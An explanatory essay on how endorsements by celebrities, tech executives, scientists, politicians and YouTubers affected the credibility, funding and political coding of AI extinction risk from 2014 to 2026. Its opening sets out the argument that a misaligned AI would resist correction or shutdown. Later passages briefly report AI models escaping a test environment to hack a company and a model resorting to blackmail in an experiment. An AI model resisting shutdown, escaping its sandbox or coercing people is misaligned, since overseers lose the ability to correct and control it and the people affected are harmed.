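# How celebrity and tech-executive endorsement shaped the credibility and political coding of AI risk

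## Who has warned about AI, and what their endorsement could change

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a large-scale catastrophe, including human extinction or a loss of human control. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Engineers train these systems on data instead of writing rules for their behaviour, and cannot yet reliably tell what goals a trained system has acquired. People who make this claim argue that a system whose goals differed from its makers' intentions would have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, because it could not achieve those goals if it were switched off. If it could plan better than its operators, they might not regain control. Many of them also fear that a government or criminal group could use a very capable system to design a pathogen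 or attack a power grid. Some sceptics doubt that superintelligence is near, while others doubt that a machine would acquire such goals or that engineers would fail to notice in time. Job loss, fraud, faked images and chatbots that harm children are separate problems, though campaigners often raise them alongside AI risk.

Few people can check the argument that AI risk is serious. Since 2014, most of the public has heard it from famous people, such as a physicist, a billionaire and, more recently, a prince or a YouTuber. An endorsement here is a public statement, signature, donation or appearance by which a well-known person supports the argument. Observers disagree about how these endorsements affected the argument's standing with journalists, researchers, funders and the two main US parties.

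### The endorsers, 2014 to 2026

The idea that AI could be dangerous is decades older than its famous backers. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about the danger, *Superintelligence*, which came out in the summer of 2014. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI developers were "summoning the demon". On 2 December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

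Both men then signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded that year, released in January 2015. The letter was far milder than their own statements. The signers asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and did not use the word "extinction". The mild wording probably helped the organisers recruit from inside the field. Leading researchers such as Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun signed alongside the celebrities, though LeCun later became one of the best-known critics of warnings about AI risk. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

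The next major appeal was blunter and came after OpenAI's ChatGPT had introduced the technology to the general public. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and usually known as the pause letter, the signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They mentioned propaganda and job loss as well as "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also objected to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders", which sits awkwardly with Musk's prominence in news reports about the letter. Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signers, and named Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in the first sentence.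 The chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, appeared further down. The institute's count of signers later reached 31,810. The leading companies did not pause, as Otto, the editor of the trade site CyberScoop, noted when the institute returned with a new campaign in 2025.

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the extinction statement. Its single sentence declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) among the signers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Nobody in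 Meta's leadership signed. Press reports counted more than 350 signers on the first day. The statement contains no request for a pause or for any particular law, which made it easy for a chief executive to sign.

The Center for AI Safety also meant its *Statement on AI Risk* for an audience other than the public. The group explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge exists when the people who hold a view also know that the others hold it. A researcher who feared ridicule in 2022 could see Hinton's name among the signatories in June 2023.

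Statesmen began to join these warnings in numbers in February 2024, when The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures, and the Future of Life Institute issued an appeal that listed "ungoverned AI" alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It drew 2,672 signatures. The institute's next large effort, the superintelligence statement, had a much wider range of signers. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025, though the institute's own pages carry earlier and later dates. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), written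 for the institute, lists signers including a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The institute's list of notable names does not include the chiefs of the big laboratories, who were so prominent in 2023.

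The number of signatories to that statement grew quickly. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) gives more than 700 at launch, while the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, the organiser, gave a figure of over 15,000 from the same day. The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000, and the total has since passed 134,000.

Organisations joined individuals in supporting the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute announced on 4 March 2026. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition drafted it in several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans. The organisations included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The individuals included Bannon,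 Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

Its text lists 33 principles (AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34), and only some of them concern AI risk. One repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, and others require an off-switch and forbid systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. Most of the rest concern children, privacy, monopoly, liability and family life. A teachers' union could sign because it worries about children using chatbots and have no opinion about extinction. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, attached its own statement, in which it supported "the spirit" of the principles and discussed collective bargaining, retraining and copyright at length.

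In the summer of 2026 the industry again backed a public statement on AI, and this time its staff signed too. In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development should that become necessary. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the first count, and a day later Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a campaign that had moved from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres to the industry.

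Online video creators are the latest group to warn about AI. In the Team Human pledge of autumn 2026, they ask for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, which covered the pledge in its *AI Safety Newsletter* on 13 October, will take the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Anyone may sign. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* opens with a combined audience of more than 300 million subscribers, including 83 million for the engineer and entertainer Mark Rober and nearly 26 million for the animated science channel Kurzgesagt. The total adds together each channel's subscriptions, so someone who follows five of the channels is counted five times.

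The signature counts on these texts measure different things. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its 2023 signers by email or personal contact. The 134,000 signers of the superintelligence statement are overwhelmingly members of the public. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is open to organisations and "prominent individuals", preferably with an institutional address. A larger total therefore does not show that more scientists or powerful people had been persuaded.

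Not every famous person who speaks about AI warns of extinction. Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI discussed unemployment, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* pointed out that it did not explicitly mention extinction.

### What an endorser can lend

When people cannot judge a claim themselves, they rely on what they know about the person making it. This information is called a source cue. For example, a shopper might choose a toothpaste because dentists recommend it. Relying on a source cue is often sensible, but how well it works depends on what the speaker knows and wants. The signers of the AI letters fall into four broad groups, and each offers something different.

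Scientists add expertise to a warning about AI. Hinton's worry is some evidence about the argument itself, because he helped to invent the methods at issue. Scientists from other fields add less, and organisers do not always emphasise the difference. Of the five Nobel laureates behind the superintelligence statement, only Hinton won a prize for work on AI. Two of the others are physicists, one is an economist, and one led a campaign against nuclear weapons.

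Executives who endorse warnings about AI bring access to policymakers. In July 2026, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios. Few academics get such meetings. Executives also know what their unreleased systems can do. But they have a stake in the industry, which can make their warnings either more or less credible. If a tobacco executive says that cigarettes kill, people believe him because the admission costs him money. A warning from an AI executive can look like the same kind of admission, but it also advertises the product's power, and new rules might hurt smaller rivals more. This second concern is called regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that bind them for their own benefit. One principle in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, evidently written with this in mind, would deny AI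 companies "undue influence over rules that govern them".

Celebrities without expertise draw attention to warnings about AI. AFP opened its report on the superintelligence statement with Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Bannon, and mentioned Hinton in the third sentence. Online creators also draw attention, but their followers hear from them every week and may trust them more than they would a film star. Organisers seek out these audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually made videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on how to explain that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

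Politicians' endorsements appeal to group loyalty. Bannon's signature is little evidence about machine learning, but it shows Trump voters that someone on their side holds this view. Endorsements from clergy and union leaders have a similar effect on their congregations and members. A number of politicians outside the United States have also signed. ControlAI, the campaign group behind *Superintelligent AI*, claims the support of more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers, including a former British minister for AI.

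The categories overlap. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, listed Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", though all three ran AI companies. Musk has been a celebrity throughout the period and an executive with a stake in AI for most of it. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and started a competitor, xAI, in the year he signed the pause letter. Listeners may see him as either, and since his work for the Trump campaign in 2024 they may also see him as a politician.

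Explaining Musk's case requires three political terms. A party cue is a source cue that tells people which political party holds a position. Most voters have not read the text of a ballot measure on water bonds, but they know how to vote once they see which party recommends it. Backlash is the reverse, when people move away from a position because opponents they dislike have taken it up. A man with no view on cycle lanes may come to resent them when a mayor he dislikes campaigns for them. Political coding is the process by which cues and backlash, if they go on long enough, make a position seem to belong to one party or camp. This happened to electric cars in the United States, where for years many drivers took one in the driveway as a sign that its owner voted Democrat.

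Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, not what they believe about it. Nearly everyone wants fewer potholes, for example, but hardly anyone chooses a president on that basis. An endorsement could raise the salience of AI risk without changing people's beliefs about it, or change their beliefs without raising its salience, so a survey that measures only one could miss an effect on the other.

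A bipartisan list of signers is an attempt to use party cues without setting off backlash. The Future of Life Institute asked its newsletter readers who would have predicted Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on one letter. Such a list gives each camp a friendly cue if conservatives learn only of Bannon and liberals only of Rice, but it could repel both if each hears mainly about the other side's signer. It also matters that opponents of AI risk warnings come from several camps. McQue's NPR guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), presents the dispute as one among many competing voices and pictures Bannon and Hinton with the Trump adviser David Sacks and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

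### Four outcomes, and the trouble with before and after

Endorsers could have changed at least four things. The first is news coverage, meaning how much reporters write about AI risk and whom they quote. The second is expert opinion, meaning what AI researchers and scholars in neighbouring fields think of the claim and whether they feel able to say so openly. The third is money, which covers grants, donations and public research budgets. The fourth is party alignment, meaning how far Democrats and Republicans differ in their views. The usual measure of alignment is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the two parties' supporters on the same survey question.

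An endorsement can have both good and bad effects. A prince may attract media coverage but irritate professors. A billionaire's donation funds laboratories but also gives critics a reason to distrust their research. How the endorsements affected each group therefore matters more than whether they "worked" or "backfired" overall.

For any of the four, comparing the periods before and after an endorsement cannot establish its effect, because endorsements are not randomly timed. OpenAI released GPT-4, which could pass a bar exam, on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the pause letter. If newspapers wrote more about AI risk that April, the cause may have been Musk and Wozniak's endorsement, GPT-4, or both. Musk's 2014 warnings came after he read Bostrom's book, which other influential people were also reading. Some of the money would have come without endorsements from people like Hawking,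 because effective altruism, a philanthropic movement funded largely by technology fortunes, had already made AI risk one of its main causes.

Sometimes growing concern about AI leads to an endorsement, rather than the other way round. One creator on the Team Human page, who runs the channel Joseph's Machines, says he signed because AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company in July 2026. If his viewers are more worried by Christmas, he may have influenced them, or they may have read the same news. The campaign's page also cites a poll in which 68 per cent of voters backed a pause on advanced AI, so the creators who signed joined a cause that was already popular. Similarly, ControlAI credits its support among lawmakers in Parliament partly to thousands of messages from the public.

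It is also hard to isolate the effect of one endorser when many sign together. The superintelligence statement presented a duke, high-ranking military figures, five laureates and two evangelicals to the public on the same morning, along with an opinion poll that the organisers had commissioned. Counting articles cannot show how much of the response was due to the duke. A lack of response is also hard to interpret. The laboratories ignored the pause letter, but it may still have influenced legislators or changed how the laboratories behaved a year later.

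Researchers can partly separate the effect of an endorsement from the effects of news and timing. They can show the same warning to two randomly chosen groups, change only the speaker's name, and compare the answers. This rules out news and timing as explanations for the difference, but reading one paragraph in a survey is unlike living through ten years of headlines. Researchers can also study places or groups that an endorsement did not reach, or an issue with a longer history, such as climate change, on which famous advocates and party leaders took sides decades ago. None of these methods is conclusive alone, so a claim about the endorsers deserves more confidence when two of them support it.

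People disagree about what effect the endorsers had. Some think they made AI risk respectable, so that journalists, scientists and donors took up an idea they had been ignoring. Others think they discredited it, because experts saw celebrities talking outside their competence and executives promoting their own products. A third group thinks the lasting effect was political, because the endorsers tied the idea to a party and this now affects who will listen to it. A fourth thinks the endorsers mattered little, because people formed their opinions from what AI systems did and would have thought much the same whoever had signed the letters.

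## The view that famous names made AI risk a serious subject and brought it money

People who credit the endorsers argue that famous names brought AI risk serious attention that the arguments alone had not. They point to how isolated the subject was before 2015, when a few institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area worked on it with money from a handful of technology investors, and many computer scientists associated it with the *Terminator* films. By the end of 2023, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had both repeated an extinction warning in major speeches, and Britain had set up a government body to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

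Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit founded in 2000. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) points out that Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and the most cited researchers all say the danger is real, so anyone who worries about AI can speak with authority and ask doubters what they know that these experts do not. He adds that listeners copy the speaker's attitude. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, the audience will treat the belief as shameful. If he is right, endorsements work partly by giving people who already agreed the confidence to persuade others.

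### Musk's $10 million and the first grants

Musk made the first large donation, but the scientists' endorsements came before it. In January 2015 he attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, which produced the open letter on robust and beneficial AI. He then promised the institute $10 million for research. Writing for the institute, Kumar (2015) says in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the researchers' agreement moved Musk to give. But he hardly needed persuading. He had been warning about AI for months, and a Cambridge institute's announcement of the gift, *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), described him as an advisor. The letter more likely affected when he gave and to whom, and it let him present the money as support for leading researchers' views.

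The institute offered $6 million of this money in a first round of grants, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the round as the first to seek mainstream academic work on the subject. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 because it judged that there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. Musk had also required the institute to spend his money evenly over three years, which made one-year projects awkward to fund. In July 2015 the institute announced 37 projects and about $7 million in total, though its page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million.

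The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the money, for a research centre under Bostrom, whose book Musk had praised. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make Bostrom's institute the world's largest working on smarter-than-human machines. Most awards were far smaller. AI Impacts, a project that studies when machines might match human abilities, received $49,310, enough to pay a part-time researcher for about a year. Other grantees studied autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI and ways for robots to explain their decisions, so only part of the round concerned AI risk in the strict sense.

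The recipients' standing probably mattered more than the size of the grants. Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received one, as did one of his predecessors and the president of the field's main international conference. A computer scientist who wanted to work on safety could now point to leaders of the profession who were doing the same. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was too little to fund one graduate student.

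Open Philanthropy reviewed the results a year and a half later. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or joined. Open Philanthropy believed the round had raised the "perceived legitimacy and necessity" of safety research, and its staff had the impression that press articles had become somewhat more accurate and sympathetic. Its doubts deserve more attention than its praise, because it had paid for part of the round and the institute's staff read the review before publication. It thought eight grants had gone to effective altruists who might well have done similar work anyway, and it worried that some academics had relabelled their existing work as safety research. It had noted earlier that deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, was under-represented among the winners.

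The same review describes the best-documented path from an endorsement to public money. A programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in American universities, contacted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, partly because of the 2015 open letter. Musk and Hawking had signed the letter too, but the director approached Russell, who pressed for similar language in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over government research calls than it had supposed.

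### OpenAI's billion

In December 2015, Musk joined a much larger funding pledge. According to the founding announcement, which the institute reprinted as *OpenAI announced* (2015), Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other funders had "committed $1 billion" to a new non-profit laboratory. The founders presented the laboratory as a safer alternative to leaving advanced AI to companies such as Google.

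The figure was chosen partly for publicity. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) later said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together about a seventh of the announced total.

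Musk defended the value of his own famous name when he sued OpenAI over its conversion into a for-profit business. He testified in April 2026 that he had given $38 million (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026), though in 2023 he had claimed $100 million. He said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that without him OpenAI "would not exist". A jury rejected his suit the next month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk may be right that his name helped OpenAI recruit scientists whom Google could have paid more. But OpenAI then released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race that the pause letter's signers wanted to halt, so OpenAI is a doubtful example of fame bringing money to AI safety.

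### Two cryptocurrency fortunes

The largest gift to the Future of Life Institute came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whom most newspaper readers had never heard of. In 2021 he gave the institute a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose promoters had sent it to him unasked. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that contributions rose from about $482,000 in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021. All donors together had given $12.8 million over the five years to 2019, a period that includes Musk's grant programme.

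The institute lost some of that value when it sold assets, recording losses of $124 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022. It reported $379 million in expenses in 2022 but paid only about $2 million in salaries, so it probably passed most of the gift to other organizations. Part of the money now serves as an endowment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach, and used its endowment to pay for what its income did not cover.

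Celebrity endorsers deserve little credit for Buterin's gift, since he had already supported MIRI in 2017 and the tokens had cost him nothing. The gift's influence on later endorsements is clearer, because it helped to sustain the organisation that ran the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. The publicity also brought in few new donors. An earlier edition of the institute's *Finances* reports $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024, the year after the pause letter, against spending of about $17 million. The institute did only limited fundraising that year, but after its letter made headlines around the world, it might have expected more unsolicited donations.

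The other fortune belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had been an effective altruist since his student days. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed more than $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other causes. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX entities between May and September, according to the exchange's bankruptcy lawyers. FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic.

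The fund lasted nine months. FTX had been using its customers' deposits and could not pay when customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some charities had to plan without money they had already budgeted, and others faced demands to return what they had spent. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay about $27 million. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. He had been famous himself, and FTX's advertisements had featured film stars and athletes. Groups that had accepted his support now had to answer for their association with him.

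### Donors who needed no persuading

Much of the field's steadier money came from people who had accepted the argument before celebrities took it up. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, read essays by MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, then helped found the institutes in Cambridge and Boston that Musk later supported. Thiel was backing MIRI years before Hawking spoke to the BBC. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn, Buterin, Open Philanthropy, the Thiel Foundation and two anonymous Ethereum investors among donors who have given at least $500,000 each.

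Open Philanthropy soon outspent Musk. It gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start a centre under Russell at Berkeley, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million in 2019 to found a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University in Washington. These grants total about $90 million, compared with $48 million for Musk's pledge to the institute and his own figure for what he gave OpenAI. If fame brought the field money directly, most of that money came from Musk himself. The Philadelphia Inquirer estimates that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

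Open Philanthropy's staff also had close ties to the field they funded, and did not need famous people to persuade them that AI was dangerous. In the 2015 round, they disclosed connections to applicants that included a former MIRI director on their own staff, a current director who shared a house with two colleagues, and several friends at Bostrom's institute.

The endorsers may still have affected how donors who were already convinced spent their money, since a foundation cannot build an academic field if respectable academics refuse its grants. Open Philanthropy credited the 2015 conference with attracting prominent people who had shown no earlier interest in AI safety, and thought that many left taking it more seriously. It also wrote that the institute had brought "attention and credibility" to the subject. Two months after the conference, Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority. Moskovitz's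 money would probably have gone to AI risk anyway, but without the letter and the conference, more of it might have gone to a few institutes already committed to the cause and less to Berkeley and Georgetown.

### Governments in 2023

Politicians began quoting the one-sentence extinction statement within months. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it on 13 September 2023 in her annual address to the European Parliament. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it six weeks later in a speech at the Royal Society in London and attributed it to leading AI experts. Neither leader had to defend the claim personally, since the signers had already done so.

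Critics of the statement also think it worked. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that executives used remote dangers to distract politicians from existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He says that official documents from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, and that von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments after repeating their warning. He overstates the change on the American side. The Obama White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control, and noted that industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. The report concluded, however, that such long-term concerns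 should have little influence on current policy.

Much besides the list of signers had changed by 2023. Officials could now try ChatGPT for themselves, for example. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei privately on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement was published with their signatures, and the government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. The statement probably gave Sunak a convenient quotation for a policy he had begun to adopt.

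He used it to promote the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The governments present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. These are the best evidence that AI risk had become a subject for governments, and they outlasted the news coverage, unlike most results of an open letter.

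Musk attended the summit and held a public conversation with Sunak after it closed. PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* reported that the prime minister told the BBC Musk had both invested in AI and spoken about its risks for more than a decade. Musk's warnings had thus helped get him invited, as had his companies. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, thought that a government interested in serious policymaking would have invited different people. Musk's fame brought attention, but the organisers could not control what the press covered. Many of the next day's headlines were about his prediction, made during the conversation, that AI would eventually make all jobs unnecessary.

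The British public supported the summit more than its emphasis on risk. In a Savanta survey of 2,060 people for PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit*, 76 per cent thought it important for Britain to host the event. Only 18 per cent wanted the government to concentrate more on AI's risks than on its opportunities, while 25 per cent preferred the reverse and 46 per cent wanted equal attention to both. Sunak was therefore acting on advice from officials, scientists and executives, whom expert endorsements could reach, rather than answering a popular demand to put danger first.

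### SB 1047, or what endorsers could not do

California's Senate Bill 1047 tested politicians' concern about AI risk more than speeches and summits did, because it would have bound companies based in the state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

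Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. On 26 August, two days before the State Assembly voted, Musk wrote that California should "probably" pass it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. In September more than 120 people from film and television, including Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and J. J. Abrams, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, as did the actors' union. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with venture capitalists and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

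Musk and the actors spoke up too late to influence the State Senate, which had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. By September only Governor Newsom's decision remained, and they failed to sway him. Musk was poorly placed to persuade a Democratic governor, having endorsed Trump in July and announced that he would move two company headquarters out of California. The actors had better relations with Newsom, who had signed two bills earlier in September that restrict the use of AI to copy performers' voices and likenesses. Their union knew more about that subject than he did and was defending its members' livelihoods. But on catastrophic risk the actors could offer publicity, while the companies could tell Newsom that a major California industry was at stake.

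A single veto cannot show whether the bill needed different endorsers or a different message, and its supporters still disagree. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to demand tougher rules. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He cites the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who had attacked AI regulation as a handicap against China or a benefit to established companies. He also argues that people who truly feared extinction would never have asked for annual reports. His examples are weak evidence about California, where a Democrat vetoed the bill for other reasons. Soares concedes that the episode fits both his view and his friend's.

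A year later, Newsom signed a law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and omits the earlier bill's liability provisions. It drew on the work of an expert panel that Newsom had convened after the veto, whose leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the new bill before it passed. Newsom acted once the experts he had chosen gave him a version that some of the industry would accept, and Hollywood had little to do with it.

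### Paying for messengers

Some campaigners now pay to reach a popular speaker's audience. Viewing figures that ControlAI gave The Philadelphia Inquirer show why. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

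The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects since it began a programme for digital creators in 2025. It plans to spend $100,000 a month, which over a year would equal about a fifth of its 2025 media and outreach budget. A separate scheme, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that they devoted 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work counted towards this, so creators could meet the condition without mentioning extinction.

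A view count shows that people started a video, and the person who made it may not agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, though he took the other side seriously. A video's title can also matter as much as its presenter. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, published a video on an experiment in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research. It then reached 10 million views.

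By paying creators, funders are also admitting that the earlier approach left most people unmoved, even though AI risk had become respectable among experts. Grants had been aimed at universities, laboratories and governments for a decade when the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

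Some of the money pays for coordination among people who are already well known. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), a hostile review of a documentary about AI, reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. Tristan Harris, the center's co-founder, appears in the film as a moderate between optimists and pessimists, and the film ends with his appeal to viewers. Weiss-Blatt objects that audiences did not learn about the grant. A viewer who took Harris for an independent judge would give his opinion too much weight, though accepting the grant does not make him insincere.

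Soares describes how he and Yudkowsky sought praise from famous people for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on superintelligence. They wrote to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey without an introduction, and few replied. They had much more success with people they could reach through friends of friends, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time.

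Soares takes these replies as a sign that people respond well to blunt warnings. Even the friend who had helped to draft SB 1047 said that they were changing his sense of which opinions were acceptable in Washington. The sample is favourable, however, because people who dislike a book seldom write praise for its cover. Soares also admits that the table of who had been asked "devolved into chaos". Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. The members of Congress who praised the book to him in private were not yet willing to do so publicly.

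## The view that famous and self-interested names made experts distrust the idea

Some people working in AI declined to comment on Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Their field had been uneasy about warnings from famous people since 2014. Researchers who object to the endorsers complain that people such as Musk and Hawking did not know enough about AI to judge its dangers, and that the executives who warn of extinction profit from the fear. Recruiting experts to sign warnings answers the first complaint, but not the second if those experts work for AI companies.

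### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015), he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in a few centuries and then suffer from overcrowding, but nobody could usefully work on that problem now. The interviewer contrasted Ng, who built AI for a living, with Musk and Hawking, who were "not intimately familiar" with the technology. Ng put the comparison more briefly at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, saying that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

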